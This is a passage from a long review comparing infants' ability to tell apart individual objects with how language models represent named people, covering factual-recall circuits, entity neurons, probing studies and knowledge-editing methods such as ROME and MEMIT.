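Whichever explanation is right, infants at this age could not use visible differences to tell apart two members of the same kind, such as two ducks. Knowing about kinds only helps tell apart objects of different kinds, such as a duck and a ball. A language model that stores facts about thousands of actors also has to tell apart members of the same kind, because most of the people it could confuse with a given actor are also actors.

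### Why infants ignore differences they can see

Wilcox and Baillargeon argue that younger infants already have an ability that Xu and Carey's task didn't reveal. In that task, once the screen is gone, an infant has to remember the earlier event, work out how many objects it involved and compare that with the scene on the stage, which Wilcox and Baillargeon call event mapping. In event monitoring, the infant watches one continuous event and only has to notice whether each part fits with what came before. They found that infants could use differences in appearance at seven and a half months in a monitoring task and at nine and a half months in a very simple mapping task. In the simple mapping task, a box went behind a screen, a ball came out from the other side and stayed in view, and the screen dropped to show that the box had gone. Infants looked longer at this than they did when the same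 ball had gone behind the screen and come out again.

Even younger infants, at four and a half months, looked longer when a ball disappeared behind a narrow screen and a box came out the other side than when the screen was wide. Wilcox and Baillargeon interpreted this to mean that the infants took the ball and the box to be two objects and realized that they could not both fit behind the narrow screen. Van de Walle and colleagues suggest that the infants may instead have seen a ball turn into a box and found that surprising. Adults often see a single changing object when one thing disappears and another emerges along a smooth path. If the infants did too, their longer looking doesn't show whether they counted two objects.

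Difficulty matters, but Xu and colleagues argued that it cannot explain all the results. Twelve-month-olds who can handle a screen, several appearances and a complicated toy duck should also manage two balls that differ only in color, yet they failed to. Naming the toys helped nine-month-olds even though it gave them more to process.

Lin, Stavans and colleagues (2024), in *Infants Can Use Temporary or Scant Categorical Information to Individuate Objects*, review an even stranger failure. In an earlier experiment, 12-month-olds watched two red cups, one striped and one dotted, come out in turn from behind a screen. When the screen dropped, the infants were not surprised to see only one cup, or even no cup at all. But when the same cup had appeared on both sides of the screen, they were surprised to find nothing. Nine-month-olds did much the same after a toy wolf and a ball came out of a box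 one at a time. They were not surprised when the experimenter shook the box and it made no sound, as if it were empty.

This is a problem for the comparison with the leaf on the sidewalk, because someone unsure whether there are one or two objects should still be surprised to find none. It is also a problem for Wilcox and Baillargeon's original explanation, since an infant who had correctly counted two cups should notice that both were missing.

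Lin and colleagues propose that infants track objects with two mental systems. One maintains object files and counts objects using only broad descriptions of what a thing is, such as "human" or "ball", and where it is, such as "behind the screen". The other handles physical reasoning and also uses details such as color and size, once infants have learned that these matter in a given kind of event. Suppose two different balls come out in turn from behind a screen. The object-file system counts one object, because both are balls and both come from behind the screen, while the physical-reasoning system counts two. During the event, infants rely on the physical-reasoning system's count. When the event ends, they can store a memory of it only if the two counts match. Here they don't, so the infants have no expectation about what comes next.

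This explains why small changes to the procedure affect the results so much. Infants of nine and a half months succeed with a ball and a block if there is a transparent panel behind the screen. When the screen drops, the objects are still behind something, so the same event continues and the physical-reasoning count still applies. Leaving one object in view at the end also helps. "Next to the screen" and "behind the screen" are different descriptions, so the infant can open a second file.

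The proposal also predicts that any description that distinguishes two objects should help, even one unrelated to their kinds. Lin and colleagues tested this with 96 infants aged 14 months, using two cylinders that differed only in color and pattern. Infants first saw one cylinder resting on a base and the other holding the base up. The cylinders then came out from behind a screen one at a time, and the screen dropped to reveal only one. The infants succeeded, apparently because they could distinguish the cylinder that had been on the base from the one that had been under it. In a second experiment, nine-month-olds succeeded with two objects of different shapes if they had first seen groups of similarly shaped objects standing still.

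An object can stop holding something up at any moment, so infants in the first experiment were not relying on the assumption that objects never change kind. They also seem to have linked each cylinder to its own past. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to the selective update test, although the infants could have used the cylinders' colors to tell which was which.

### Whether infants need object files at all

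Hildebrandt, Lonnemann and Glauer (2020), in *Why Not Just Features?*, argue that physical reasoning based on features can explain the results without object files. They examined six experimental designs that an earlier version of the two-system proposal was meant to explain. Physical reasoning alone predicts what infants do in five of them. In the sixth, two objects of the same kind come out from behind one screen and infants end up with no expectation, a result that neither system predicts by itself. Hildebrandt and colleagues suggest that these infants have not yet learned what usually follows that sequence of features.

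Hildebrandt and colleagues use "features" to mean anything that makes a perceptual difference, including patterns and changes. A scene with two ducks always looks different from a scene with one, so an infant could learn to expect one pattern after another without representing either duck as an individual. A video camera records all the information needed to tell the scenes apart without representing any objects. Some neural networks predict the next frame of a video, also without representing objects. The researchers claim only that such predictions are possible without object files, not that infants work like these networks.

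Hildebrandt and colleagues' account of the two-screen experiments is less convincing. They suggest that infants could distinguish two screens from one by the visible edges and form different expectations. But in the experiments by Spelke and colleagues, both groups of infants saw two screens and differed only in whether they saw something cross the gap. Hildebrandt and colleagues could say that movement in the gap is also a feature, but they would then need to explain why an empty gap should lead four-month-olds to expect a pattern with two rods in it when they had never seen two rods at once. The idea that objects follow continuous paths explains this directly.

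They also suggest that infants may have no expectations about number at all. But Izard, Dehaene-Lambertz and Dehaene (2008), in *Distinct Cerebral Pathways for Object Identity and Number in Human Infants*, offer some evidence that even younger infants register number. They recorded electrical activity from the scalps of three-month-olds watching a stream of pictures, most of which showed the same number of the same object. Occasionally the number or the object changed, and the two kinds of change produced different patterns of activity. This was true for two objects against three as well as for larger sets. Izard and colleagues controlled for features such as the size and density of the objects. However, an infant could notice that a set had grown from two to three without following any member of it, so the result is better evidence for sensitivity to number than for object files.

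Hildebrandt and colleagues also object on philosophical grounds that object files take for granted what they are supposed to explain. A popular comparison is with a company that tracks its trucks by moving pins on a map, which works only if someone can already tell which truck is which. Marcus's numbered records have the same gap. Infants may still have object files, but the files are at most part of an explanation, which must also cover how a file is connected to its object. For infants, the best candidate for that connection is the object's path.

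Hildebrandt and colleagues suggest an experiment in which a child plays with several toy fire engines that look exactly the same, only one of which has a working siren. The child can then put the toys away in an ordinary box, where they will get mixed up, or in a box with compartments. A child who understands that the special fire engine could be lost among its duplicates should prefer the compartments. This would be a stricter test of distinctness than any of the looking-time experiments, because the child could not rely on features alone and would have to care which toy is which.

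### People and their names

Newborns can tell their mother's face from the face of a similar-looking woman. But 10-month-olds can tell a duck from a ball, and noticing the difference did not lead them to expect two toys. Xu and Carey therefore point out that reacting differently to a mother and a father does not show that an infant represents them as two individuals. Testing whether infants do so would require experiments like theirs.

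At around 10 months, infants who see a humanlike doll and a toy dog come out in turn from behind a screen expect two objects, but they do not expect two when the toys are a duck and a ball. So "human" seems to be one of the earliest kinds that infants can use to count individuals. They do not tell two humanlike dolls apart in this way. Lin and colleagues describe an experiment in which one doll had light skin, blue eyes and blond braids and the other had dark skin, brown eyes and loose dark hair. Ten-month-olds expected two dolls only when a transparent panel stood behind the screen.

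In *Infants' Individuation of Faces by Gender*, Pickron and Cheries (2019) attached photographs of real faces to foam blocks and hid them in a box. As in the earlier search experiment, infants saw either one face or two in turn come out of the box, then reached inside. The 12-month-olds searched longer for a missing object after seeing a human face and a face-shaped picture with geometric shapes instead of features. After seeing a man's face and a woman's face, they searched for 2.1 seconds on average, the same as after seeing only one face. The 24-month-olds searched for 3.9 seconds after seeing a man and a woman and 2.2 seconds after seeing one face, and 27 of the 33 children showed this difference.

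With both age groups combined, infants reliably separated men from women when the faces were white but not when they were Black. Most of the infants were white and spent most of their time with people of their own race, so experience may explain the difference. The 24-month-olds were less consistent than the 12-month-olds at separating human faces from the altered pictures, which is unexpected if the ability improves with age.

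Pickron and Cheries doubt that the older children were simply recognizing two different people, because even newborns can distinguish faces, and so the 12-month-olds should then have succeeded as well. If they are right, the two-year-olds succeeded because they treated men and women as different kinds of people. That would not show that they could separate two women seen one at a time. Infants may do better with their own families, since the experiment used photographs of strangers on foam blocks rather than familiar people who move and talk.

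Children start to treat some words as names for individuals in their second year. In *What's in a Name?* (1974), Katz, Baker and Macnamara gave dolls made-up names. Girls as young as 17 months tended to keep a word for one doll if they had heard it without an article, as in "This is Zav," but not if they had heard "This is a zav." They didn't make this distinction for blocks. Since the dolls looked different, a child could have attached the name to how the doll looked. Sorrentino's study provides stronger evidence, because three-year-olds kept the name Zavy for the original bear even when an identical bear was wearing its bib.

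By age three, children can learn a name for one individual and keep using it for only that individual when a duplicate appears. None of these experiments tests whether children keep what they know about someone when that person's name changes, or whether they let a fact about one individual override what is typical of its kind. Lin and colleagues mention an experiment which hints that infants notice when they meet something they have no record of. In it, 10-month-olds saw a toy duck come out of a box several times, then reached in and found a toy book. They kept searching, as though they realized that the book was new and the duck must still be inside.

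### Tracking individuals without a path

Infants first track objects by their continuous movement, which has no direct counterpart in text. An infant who watches a doll go behind a screen can follow its movement without knowing what a doll is, but text has only separate mentions. A reader who finds a John Smith in each of two newspaper articles is in much the same position as a 10-month-old who sees something come out from the left of a wide screen and then something come out from the right.

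The order of words can't replace a path, because a story can mention the same woman in its first and last lines, or two women in neighboring words. Words can describe a path, as when someone carries a mug to the kitchen and leaves it in the sink, but the model has to interpret the description, and writers leave out most of what happens between scenes. A later section covers how well models follow such descriptions.

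Text can also distinguish two individuals with the same name by placing them in different locations at the same time. If a John Smith was preaching in York on the morning that a John Smith was repairing a boiler in Dallas, there are two John Smiths. Infants make a similar inference when they see two toys side by side. But infants see both toys at once, whereas the evidence about the two men may be in separate documents, and a model would have to connect the dates and places to find the conflict.

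In Lin and colleagues' experiments, infants could tell two similar objects apart once they had a description that applied to only one of them. Text contains many names, and a full name usually provides such a description for two people of the same kind, such as two Swedish writers. But names and paths fail in different situations. In Wynn's work, infants could tell two identical dolls apart without names because each doll had its own path. A model that reads about two people called John Smith has no path to use when the name doesn't distinguish them.

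## How models represent named people internally

When a language model reads a name, it has to use a few word pieces to retrieve whatever it has stored about the person. Researchers have traced much of this process in small open models. By the end of the name, these models usually have a hidden state that carries many facts about the person. It is harder to show that this state represents a particular person rather than a spelling, or that it contains more than what is typical of similar people.

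### From a name to a fact

To complete the prompt "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", a model first has to combine "Michael" and "Jordan", because neither name alone identifies the player. Attention in the earliest layers carries information about "Michael" to "Jordan". Feed-forward layers then respond to the combination and add attributes, such as basketball, to the hidden state at "Jordan". In later layers, attention moves the relevant attribute to the last word, "of", where the model predicts the next word.

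This account comes mainly from *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) and *Fact Finding* (Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2023). When Geva and colleagues stopped the last word from attending to the subject's name in the middle and upper layers of GPT-2 XL and the larger GPT-J, the probability of the right answer fell by up to 60 percent.

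They also converted the hidden state at the end of the name into words, using the calculation a model normally applies to its final hidden state to make a prediction. For the quarterback Joe Montana, the highest-scoring words included "football", "NFL" and "quarterback". In the upper layers, almost half of the top 50 words for a typical subject also appeared in Wikipedia passages about that subject. Disabling early feed-forward layers in GPT-2 XL reduced this share by about 88 percent, while disabling attention reduced it by less than 30 percent.

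The final step selects the answer from many candidates. In 68 percent of the queries, an attention layer in GPT-2 XL made the model's eventual answer the top candidate at the end of the sentence, although that answer had ranked only about 1,000th on average in the hidden state at the name.

Nanda and colleagues studied the first two steps more closely, using 1,500 athletes and Pythia 2.8B, a small open model. Two layers of attention were enough to combine an athlete's first name and surname. After the next five feed-forward layers, the hidden state clearly encoded whether the athlete played baseball, basketball or American football. The researchers then spent months trying to work out how individual neurons do this, and mostly failed. They suspect the layers are little more than a large lookup table, because knowing one athlete's sport hardly helps predict another's.

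A name gives only weak hints about whether someone plays baseball or basketball, so the model must have memorized most of the answers. Sports are therefore better evidence that a model stores facts about individuals than birthplaces and nationalities that it can guess from a name.

The measurements by Geva and colleagues are less clear on this point. The words listed for Joe Montana would fit almost any retired quarterback, and in the Wikipedia comparison, a word that fits every quarterback counts as a success for each of them. For Sukarno, the first president of Indonesia, GPT-2 XL's top words included "Indonesia" and "Jakarta" but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok", which suggests that the model had partly retrieved information about Southeast Asian leaders in general. Geva and colleagues also seem to have tested GPT-2 XL on the same facts in which Saynova and colleagues later found hundreds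 of possible shortcuts.

### How later work has changed the picture

*Summing Up The Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2024) found that language models recall facts through several independent mechanisms whose contributions add up to favor the right answer. For example, some parts of the attention layers extract an athlete's sport even when a different fact is needed to complete the sentence.

The roles of feed-forward and attention layers also vary between models. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, found that GPT and Llama models fit the original account, with early feed-forward layers contributing most at the end of the name. In Alibaba's Qwen models and a DeepSeek model built on Qwen, early attention layers contributed more. One of the three methods did not show this difference, and Choe and colleagues attribute that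 to the method.

The last piece of a name does not always hold the whole name. In *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models*, Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski (2025) trained a prompt that made a model write out a full name from only the hidden state at its last piece. The best models did this for up to 65 percent of the names in a set of news articles, compared with 9 percent for random strings of three word pieces. Names that were common in a large collection of training text were easier to recover, and frequency mattered more than length. When the model could also see the original sentence, it succeeded 93 percent of the time. So models treat names as units, but they often get the spelling from the earlier text instead of storing it in the last piece's hidden state.

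Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, report something much closer to a separate record for each individual. They searched the feed-forward layers of seven models for single neurons that responded strongly and consistently to one person, place or other entity, whatever the prompt asked about it. The results were clearest in Qwen2.5-7B, where they tested 200 well-known entities and found nearly all of the best candidate neurons in the first six layers.

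Reversing the sign of the Obama neuron's output reduced the model's recall of facts about Barack Obama to about an eighth of its normal level, while recall about Donald Trump barely changed. Suppression was similarly selective for 131 of the 200 entities. Yona and colleagues also replaced names with the letter X and switched on the matching neuron in that position. On questions the model could answer when given the name, its top five candidates included a correct answer 63 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent when they switched on the wrong neuron.

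Each entity's neuron also responded to other forms of its name, such as most misspellings of "Barack Obama", variants of "FBI" and "Paris" in several languages. But in the published list of neurons, Troy and Helen of Troy share one, as do Madrid and the soccer club Atlético de Madrid, and Japan and the Empire of Japan. Both names in each pair end with the same word, which suggests that a neuron sometimes responds to a word more than to the entity. Mexico and New Mexico, however, have different neurons. Suppressing or activating such neurons had weaker and less consistent effects in the other model families, so this may be one of several ways models organize knowledge.

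### One name for several things, several names for one

Sakata and colleagues, whose experiment supplied the examples of Georgia and the Māori All Blacks, tested distinctness and independence from the name more directly. They ran about 160,000 sentences mentioning nearly 7,900 entities through GPT-2, Llama 2 in two sizes, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. They gave each model every sentence twice and recorded the hidden state at the end of the name in the second copy, so that the words after the name could affect it too.

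They then averaged the hidden states for all mentions of an entity to get a center, and assigned every mention to the nearest center. Purity is the share of the mentions around a center that belong to the most common entity there. Inverse purity is the share of an entity's mentions that end up around its own center. The overall score combines them:

score = 2 × purity × inverse purity / (purity + inverse purity)

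A score of 1 means that the model grouped every mention correctly. The models scored between 0.8 and 0.9, averaged across difficulty levels, on names that refer to more than one entity. GPT-2 scored 0.66 and the others about 0.8 on entities with more than one name. The scores peaked about a fifth of the way through the layers. Later layers in Llama 2 7B still separated entities that shared a name, but they grouped different names for one entity less well, with the score falling from 0.82 to 0.64 by the last layer. Sakata and colleagues suggest that predicting the next word interferes with this grouping.

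These scores use only 20 dimensions. In Llama 2 7B, reducing the hidden states from 4,096 numbers to 20 combinations of them lowered the score on the whole dataset by only about 3 percent, so the information is compact. But the procedure chose those combinations using the correct answers, so this result does not show that the model itself sorts mentions by entity.

Two comparisons also make the scores less impressive. FastText, which gives each word one fixed vector regardless of context, scored 0.85 on the whole dataset after the same reduction, the same as GPT-2. Most names in the data refer to only one entity, so recognizing the name is usually enough to identify the entity. On the ambiguous names, FastText scored only 0.35, but assigning random numbers to every mention scored 0.67, probably because each mention helps set the center it is then compared with. The models did better than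 chance, but by less than a score of nearly 0.9 suggests.

Sakata and colleagues also checked whether the models could use the information. They transplanted the hidden state for a name into a question asking Llama 2 13B which of two entities the name referred to, such as San Diego or San Francisco. The wrong option was always the entity with the most similar hidden states. The model chose correctly about 74 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. To test whether answers depended on the name used, they asked Llama 2 7B when organizations were founded and where their headquarters were, using different names for each organization. On average, 71 percent of the answers matched the most common answer for that organization when the names looked alike, but only 39 percent did when the names looked very different.

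### What a test on namesakes would add

Many of the ambiguous names refer to different kinds of things. In the data, "Oxford" refers to the English city 26 times, the university 13 times, a parliamentary constituency six times and a city in Mississippi six times. The two Georgias also differ in kind. People write about universities differently from cities, so a model could separate many of these mentions by recognizing the kind of thing, without representing each Oxford individually.

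The speed of the separation supports this suspicion. In Llama 2 7B, the score on ambiguous names rose from 0.38 before the first layer to 0.81 after it, and the next seven layers added only 0.06. A single layer can do little to retrieve stored knowledge about an entity, but it can mix in information from nearby words such as "university" or "Mississippi". Distinguishing Barack from Michelle Obama is a better test because both are people, but the overall scores combine such cases with easier ones.

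A stricter test would use namesakes in the same profession, such as the musicians John Williams the film composer and John Williams the classical guitarist. Even then, the word "guitar" in one text would be enough to make the hidden states differ, so the test should look for facts that the text leaves out. If a text describes a guitar recital in London, the hidden state at the name should encode Melbourne, where the guitarist was born, and not *Star Wars*, which the composer scored. That would be good evidence that the model stores the two men separately and has retrieved facts about the right one.

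Language models may confuse people who share a name. Nanda and colleagues found that the early layers of Pythia 2.8B made little use of the text before an athlete's name, so the lookup seems to depend on the name itself. They guess that a model either ignores the less famous of two namesakes or retrieves a combined record and uses context to sort out the facts later. Retrieving a combined record could still produce correct answers, but it would increase the risk of attributing one person's facts to the other.

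No published experiment seems to have tested whether a model's hidden states distinguish two people of the same kind who share a name. *When Names Cross Scripts* (2026) comes closest, with a behavioral test of whether models can tell if names in sources on the Mongol world refer to the same person. The test includes five pairs of different people with identical names. All five models got all five pairs wrong when given only the names. When given what the sources reported about dates, family and politics, they got every pair right, except that one model declined to decide on one pair. Models can therefore tell namesakes of the same kind apart when the text supplies the differences, but they could do this by noticing that the dates conflict, without having stored anything about either person.

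### Facts that a probe can find

Researchers often look for stored facts using probes, which are simple classifiers or regressions trained to extract information from a model's hidden states. Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) used probes to predict the locations of places and the death years of historical figures from the hidden states of Llama 2. They took the probes' success as evidence that the model had learned more than superficial statistics. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, repeated the analysis with static word vectors, which capture which words tend to appear near each other in text. Each name's vector was the average of the vectors for its words.

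These averages explained between 42 and 57 percent of the variation in death years, compared with 78 percent for Llama 2 7B. But the 37,539 people span nearly 2,800 years, so a probe can score well by getting the century roughly right. Within a century, the correlation between predicted and actual years never rose above 0.14 for anything Barenholtz tested, which is too weak to put people in order.

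A probe that seems to read Mozart's death year may only be detecting that he belongs with the thousands of other eighteenth-century figures, so its success is not evidence that the model stores a record of Mozart himself. The same doubt applies to any attribute that many members of a category share, such as nationality or occupation.

Barenholtz's other comparison complicates this conclusion. Wikipedia2Vec computes a separate vector for every Wikipedia article, so two people with the same name get different vectors. These vectors explained 80 percent of the variation in death years, against 82 percent for Llama 2 7B on the same people and 65 percent for averaged word vectors from the same source. Much of Llama 2's advantage over averaged word vectors could therefore come from identifying whom a name refers to, which does require information about individuals. Yet Wikipedia2Vec was no better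 than Llama 2 at ordering people within a century, even though it has a vector for each person. So neither a probe's success with centuries nor its failure to find exact dates shows whether a model has individual records.

Word vectors, which are derived from how people use words, also contain some information about whether a word names an individual or a kind. In 2017 Boleda, Gupta and Padó found that vectors for names such as "Mozart" and for common nouns such as "composer" have different statistical properties. They also found it generally easier to detect from the vectors that Mozart is a composer than that chemists are scientists. But knowing that Mozart is an individual and a composer does not distinguish him from Haydn, who is also both.

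Probes can also find information that the model never uses. Interventions such as suppressing the Obama neuron avoid this problem because they change the model's output. Editing stored facts, the subject of the next section, is a more demanding test of the same kind.

### Distinctness and independence from the name

There is fairly good evidence that models represent people with different names separately. Pythia 2.8B stores which sports athletes play, including when it could not have guessed the sport from the name, and Qwen2.5-7B can lose its facts about Obama while keeping those about Trump. When people share a name, models can use context to tell them apart, but it is unclear whether they then retrieve separate stored facts about each person. I expect models to do worse on the less famous namesake, but this is a guess based on how the early layers seem to work.

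The evidence that models represent an entity independently of its name is weaker. Models recognize misspellings and close variants, but Llama 2 7B often gave different answers about an organization when its names looked very different. Leaving the name out is a harder test. In *Before the Word*, Cárdenas Piepereit (2026) gave three small models descriptions of everyday objects and found traces of the objects' names in the hidden states, though some methods barely detected them. The paper also cites Biran et al. (2024), who studied questions that refer to an entity only indirectly, such as "the spouse of the performer of *Imagine*". The models often identified the unnamed entity in early layers, but sometimes too late to retrieve the next fact. Moving the hidden state from a later layer back to an earlier one corrected up to 66 percent of the wrong answers, so in those cases the model had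 the fact but had not identified the entity early enough to use it.

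## What editing a model's knowledge shows about where facts are attached

Finding a fact in a model's hidden states shows that the information is there, but not whether it is attached to one person or to everyone of the same kind. Changing the fact is a stronger test. Researchers might edit a model so that it treats the physicist Pierre Curie as a medical scientist. If the fact is attached to Curie as an individual, the model should give the new answer however they ask about his work, and its answers about other physicists should stay the same. Changes to other physicists would suggest that the fact was attached to a kind, while a change that disappears whenever a question avoids Curie's name would suggest that it was attached to the name. Marcus's lottery simulation was an early test of this sort, and his network failed it. After learning that Esther had won, it also identified other people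 as winners.

Researchers call such a change a knowledge edit. Most aim to correct false or outdated facts without retraining the whole model, but the side effects are also evidence about how models organize what they know. Editing a model requires access to its weights, so these experiments use open models, most with fewer than ten billion weights. The much larger models behind current chatbots may behave differently.

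### Rewriting one fact about Pierre Curie

The best-known method is rank-one model editing, or ROME, which Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. It treats a feed-forward layer, which contains two matrices, as a key-value store. The first matrix turns the hidden state into a long list of numbers, called the key. The second, W, turns the key into the value that the layer adds to the hidden state. ROME changes W in a single layer so that one key retrieves a new value.

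To choose where to edit, Meng and colleagues used causal tracing. They added random noise to a subject's name, which made the model less likely to give the right answer, and then restored the original hidden state at one position and layer to see how much of that probability returned. In GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the probability by 18.6 percentage points on average, and restoring one hidden state at the end of the name, in layer 15, recovered 8.7 points. Feed-forward layers contributed much more at this position than attention did, so ROME edits a feed-forward layer in the middle of the model.

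Changing Curie's field to medicine takes three steps:

1. Find Curie's key. ROME runs the model on about 50 short random texts, each followed by "Pierre Curie", and averages the keys at the end of the name. The result is k\*.
2. Find a value for the new fact. ROME searches for a value, v\*, that would make the model complete "Pierre Curie's area of work is" with "medicine" if the layer produced it at the end of his name. The search penalizes values that change how the model completes "Pierre Curie is a", which helps to preserve the rest of what it has stored about him.
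3. Write the new pair into the matrix, using this formula:

new W = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

Wk\* is the value that Curie's key retrieved before the edit, so v\* − Wk\* is the correction. Including C, which summarizes how keys vary across a sample of Wikipedia text, keeps the change away from the directions most common among other keys. Multiplying the new matrix by k\* gives exactly v\*.

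After the edit, GPT-2 XL wrote that Curie had collaborated with the physician Joseph Lister. When the prompt called Curie the writer's favorite scientist, the model added that he was known for inventing the first vaccine. It still placed Robert Millikan, another physicist, in astronomy. So the edit affected more than the sentence Meng and colleagues had used to make it, but left at least one other physicist's field unchanged.

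But Lister and the vaccine were not part of the edit. The model filled in details that would suit someone in medicine, and Meng and colleagues warn that edited models guess plausible facts with no basis in evidence. One of their measures compares what the model writes about the edited subject with texts about subjects who really have the new property, so a model can score well by guessing that Curie had a typical doctor's career. The measure is reasonable for testing whether an edit is convincing, but it can't show whether the model is using a record of Curie or describing doctors in general.

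### Whether similar people change too

The formula also determines how much of Curie's edit reaches anyone else. For a person with key k, the value that the layer retrieves changes by:

(v\* − Wk\*) × ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

The fraction is 1 for Curie, so he gets the whole correction. It is 0 for someone whose key has no overlap with his after C has adjusted for common directions, and anyone in between gets part of the correction. Esther's lottery win spread to other people in Marcus's network in much the same way.

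Meng and colleagues measured how far edits spread to other subjects with CounterFact, a collection of 21,919 false statements to use as edits. One edit changes the mother tongue of the French actress Danielle Darrieux to English. For this edit, the neighborhood score measures how often the model still rates French as more probable than English for other native French speakers, such as the philosopher Montesquieu. GPT-2 XL scored 78.1 percent unedited and 75.4 percent after ROME edits. Ordinary training on the new statement, restricted to one layer, reduced the score to 40.4 percent. In the larger GPT-J, the same training reduced it from 83 to 10.3 percent, while ROME reduced it to 78.9 percent.

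Ordinary training therefore reproduced Marcus's result in a real language model, giving most French speakers the actress's new language. But ROME's score shows that a transformer's weights can hold a new fact about one subject while barely affecting others of the same kind. Darrieux and Montesquieu have little in common apart from French, so a harder test would use other French actresses of her generation, or people who share her surname, because their keys are more likely to be similar to hers.

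*Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models* (Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues, 2023) made the test harder in another way, by putting the edited statement about Darrieux in front of the question about Montesquieu. In GPT-J, ROME's score fell from 0.79 to 0.33, meaning that the model usually gave the wrong answer a higher probability. The score for MEMIT, a version of ROME that spreads each edit over several layers, fell from 0.82 to 0.40. Part of the drop is unrelated to editing, because models tend to repeat words they have just read, and the unedited model's score also fell, from 0.83 to 0.63. But the drop after a ROME edit was more than twice as large. In another example, GPT-2 medium was edited to place the Louvre in Rome, and mentioning the Louvre then caused it to give Rome as Obama's birthplace.

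The edit probably did not change what the models stored about Montesquieu, because they usually answered correctly when the prompt left Darrieux out. More likely, the edit made "English" so prominent at Darrieux's name that attention carried it into the answer about Montesquieu. The overly strong edit would then have caused a failure to keep two people separate within one text. The score of 0.33 is therefore weak evidence that the model stores facts about the two people together.

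Small shares of many edits also add up. In *Perturbation-Restrained Sequential Model Editing*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024) made a series of edits to Llama 2 7B and tracked the edited matrix's condition number, the ratio between the most and the least that the matrix stretches any input. This number rose rapidly with all three editing methods they tried. They proved that a higher condition number raises the limit on how far the values retrieved by old keys can change. Shrinking the largest stretches in the accumulated changes preserved more of the model's general abilities. Marcus's database doesn't have this problem, because adding 200 facts to it doesn't change the ones already there.

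### Other facts about the same person

ROME is more likely to damage what the model knows about Curie himself. The model computes Curie's key at the end of his name, often before it has read the question, so it uses the same key to retrieve his field, his birthplace and his marriage. ROME replaces everything the layer retrieves for that key. Only the penalty on changing how the model completes "Pierre Curie is a" protects the other facts about him.

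Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) tested for this damage in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*. Editing a model to give the musician Prince a new sibling, for example, should not change its answer about who his mother was. They counted only edits that had worked and questions whose original answers the model had known. After ROME edits to GPT-2 XL, the model correctly answered 37.6 percent of questions about facts that should have stayed the same. Two other editing methods, MEMIT and MEND, scored 39.1 and 34.4 percent. ROME scored 20.6 percent on popular subjects with the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA.

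These percentages are not directly comparable with the neighborhood scores, because Cohen and colleagues required the model to produce the right answer, while the neighborhood test only compares the probabilities of two answers. But the damage to other facts about the subject is still severe. In 2025, *Precise Localization of Memories* similarly found that methods that use causal tracing to choose where to edit generally scored poorly on its measure of locality, which includes whether a subject's other attributes stay intact.

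Editing several facts about one person is also difficult, because the edits all use the same key but need different values. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) cites MEMIT-Merge, a 2025 method for resolving these conflicts.

This pattern suggests that the edited layers organize information by subject, roughly as Marcus wanted, but don't divide a subject's record into separate facts. In his scheme, changing where cat #32 is hiding doesn't affect its name or its taste for tuna. The evidence is only suggestive, however, because ROME is built on the assumption that each subject has one key. Even if a model stored facts about Prince's mother and siblings separately, an editing method that overwrites them together would still change both.

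### Aliases, descriptions and implied facts

Edits usually carry over to a person's other names. Cohen and colleagues changed facts about subjects such as Prince, then asked about them using aliases such as Prince Roger Nelson. Models gave the new answer at least 86.8 percent of the time with every method and model tested. This is some of the better evidence that what a model knows about someone doesn't depend on which name is used. But many aliases, like this one, share words with the main name. The model also had to know the original answers already, which probably removed aliases it had never connected with the person. Llama 2 7B answered inconsistently about organizations with very different names, which suggests that edits would carry over less reliably to aliases that differ more from the main name.

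Edits work much less well when a question describes the subject instead of naming it. For example, Prince founded Paisley Park Records, so if an edit gives Prince a new sibling, the model should also name that sibling when asked about the founder of Paisley Park Records. On questions like this, GPT-2 XL gave the new answer 37.7 percent of the time after ROME edits and 13.6 percent after MEND edits.

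A model could fail these questions even if it had a single record of Prince. ROME writes the new fact into one layer, and the model can use it there only if it has already identified who the question is about. In Biran's study of indirect questions, this identification sometimes happened too late, so a description may lead to the right record only after the model has passed the edited layer. Even so, the model's answers about Prince depend on how the question refers to him. Independence from the name therefore holds fairly well for familiar aliases but poorly for descriptions.

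Editing a fact often fails to change other facts that follow logically from it. If Nicholas is Prince's brother, then Prince is Nicholas's brother, but after ROME edits, GPT-2 XL correctly answered questions about such implications only 26.5 percent of the time. In GPT-J, ROME scored 53.8 percent for randomly chosen subjects but only 5.5 percent for popular ones, perhaps because editing a fact about a well-known person affects more related facts.

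Meng and colleagues had already noticed that ROME's edits work in one direction. Teaching a model that the Space Needle is Seattle's iconic landmark does not teach it that Seattle's iconic landmark is the Space Needle, so changing both takes two edits. It seems a model can store a relation between two people as two separate facts, one under each name. In Marcus's scheme, one proposition would contain both people's identifiers, and the system could find it from either.

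Some of these failures come from the editing methods rather than from the models. Cohen and colleagues also left the weights unchanged and put the new fact before the question, introduced by "Imagine that". In LLaMA, this raised the score for preserving other facts about popular subjects from 20.6 to 78 percent. GPT-3 averaged between 78 and 90 percent across all the tests but scored only 31 percent on logical implications for popular subjects, partly because it often declined to answer. So models can often use a new fact about someone and still recall the others, provided that the new fact is in the text.

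Later work has not solved the problem. *ThinkEval* (2025) reports that editing methods often change one fact and leave connected facts inconsistent with it. Researchers were still using Cohen and colleagues' tests in 2026, for example in *The Anatomy of an Edit*.

### Edits that involve kinds

A person who learns that an unfamiliar animal is a cat will assume that it has claws. In *TAXI*, Powell, Gerych and Hartvigsen (2024) tested whether edited models draw similar conclusions. They edited models to put subjects in new categories, for example by making a cobra a kind of dog, and then asked multiple-choice questions about properties the edit didn't mention, such as whether a cobra barks. The dataset contains 976 such edits. The table gives the results for Llama 2 7B and for 19 people who answered similar questions after being told to imagine the change.

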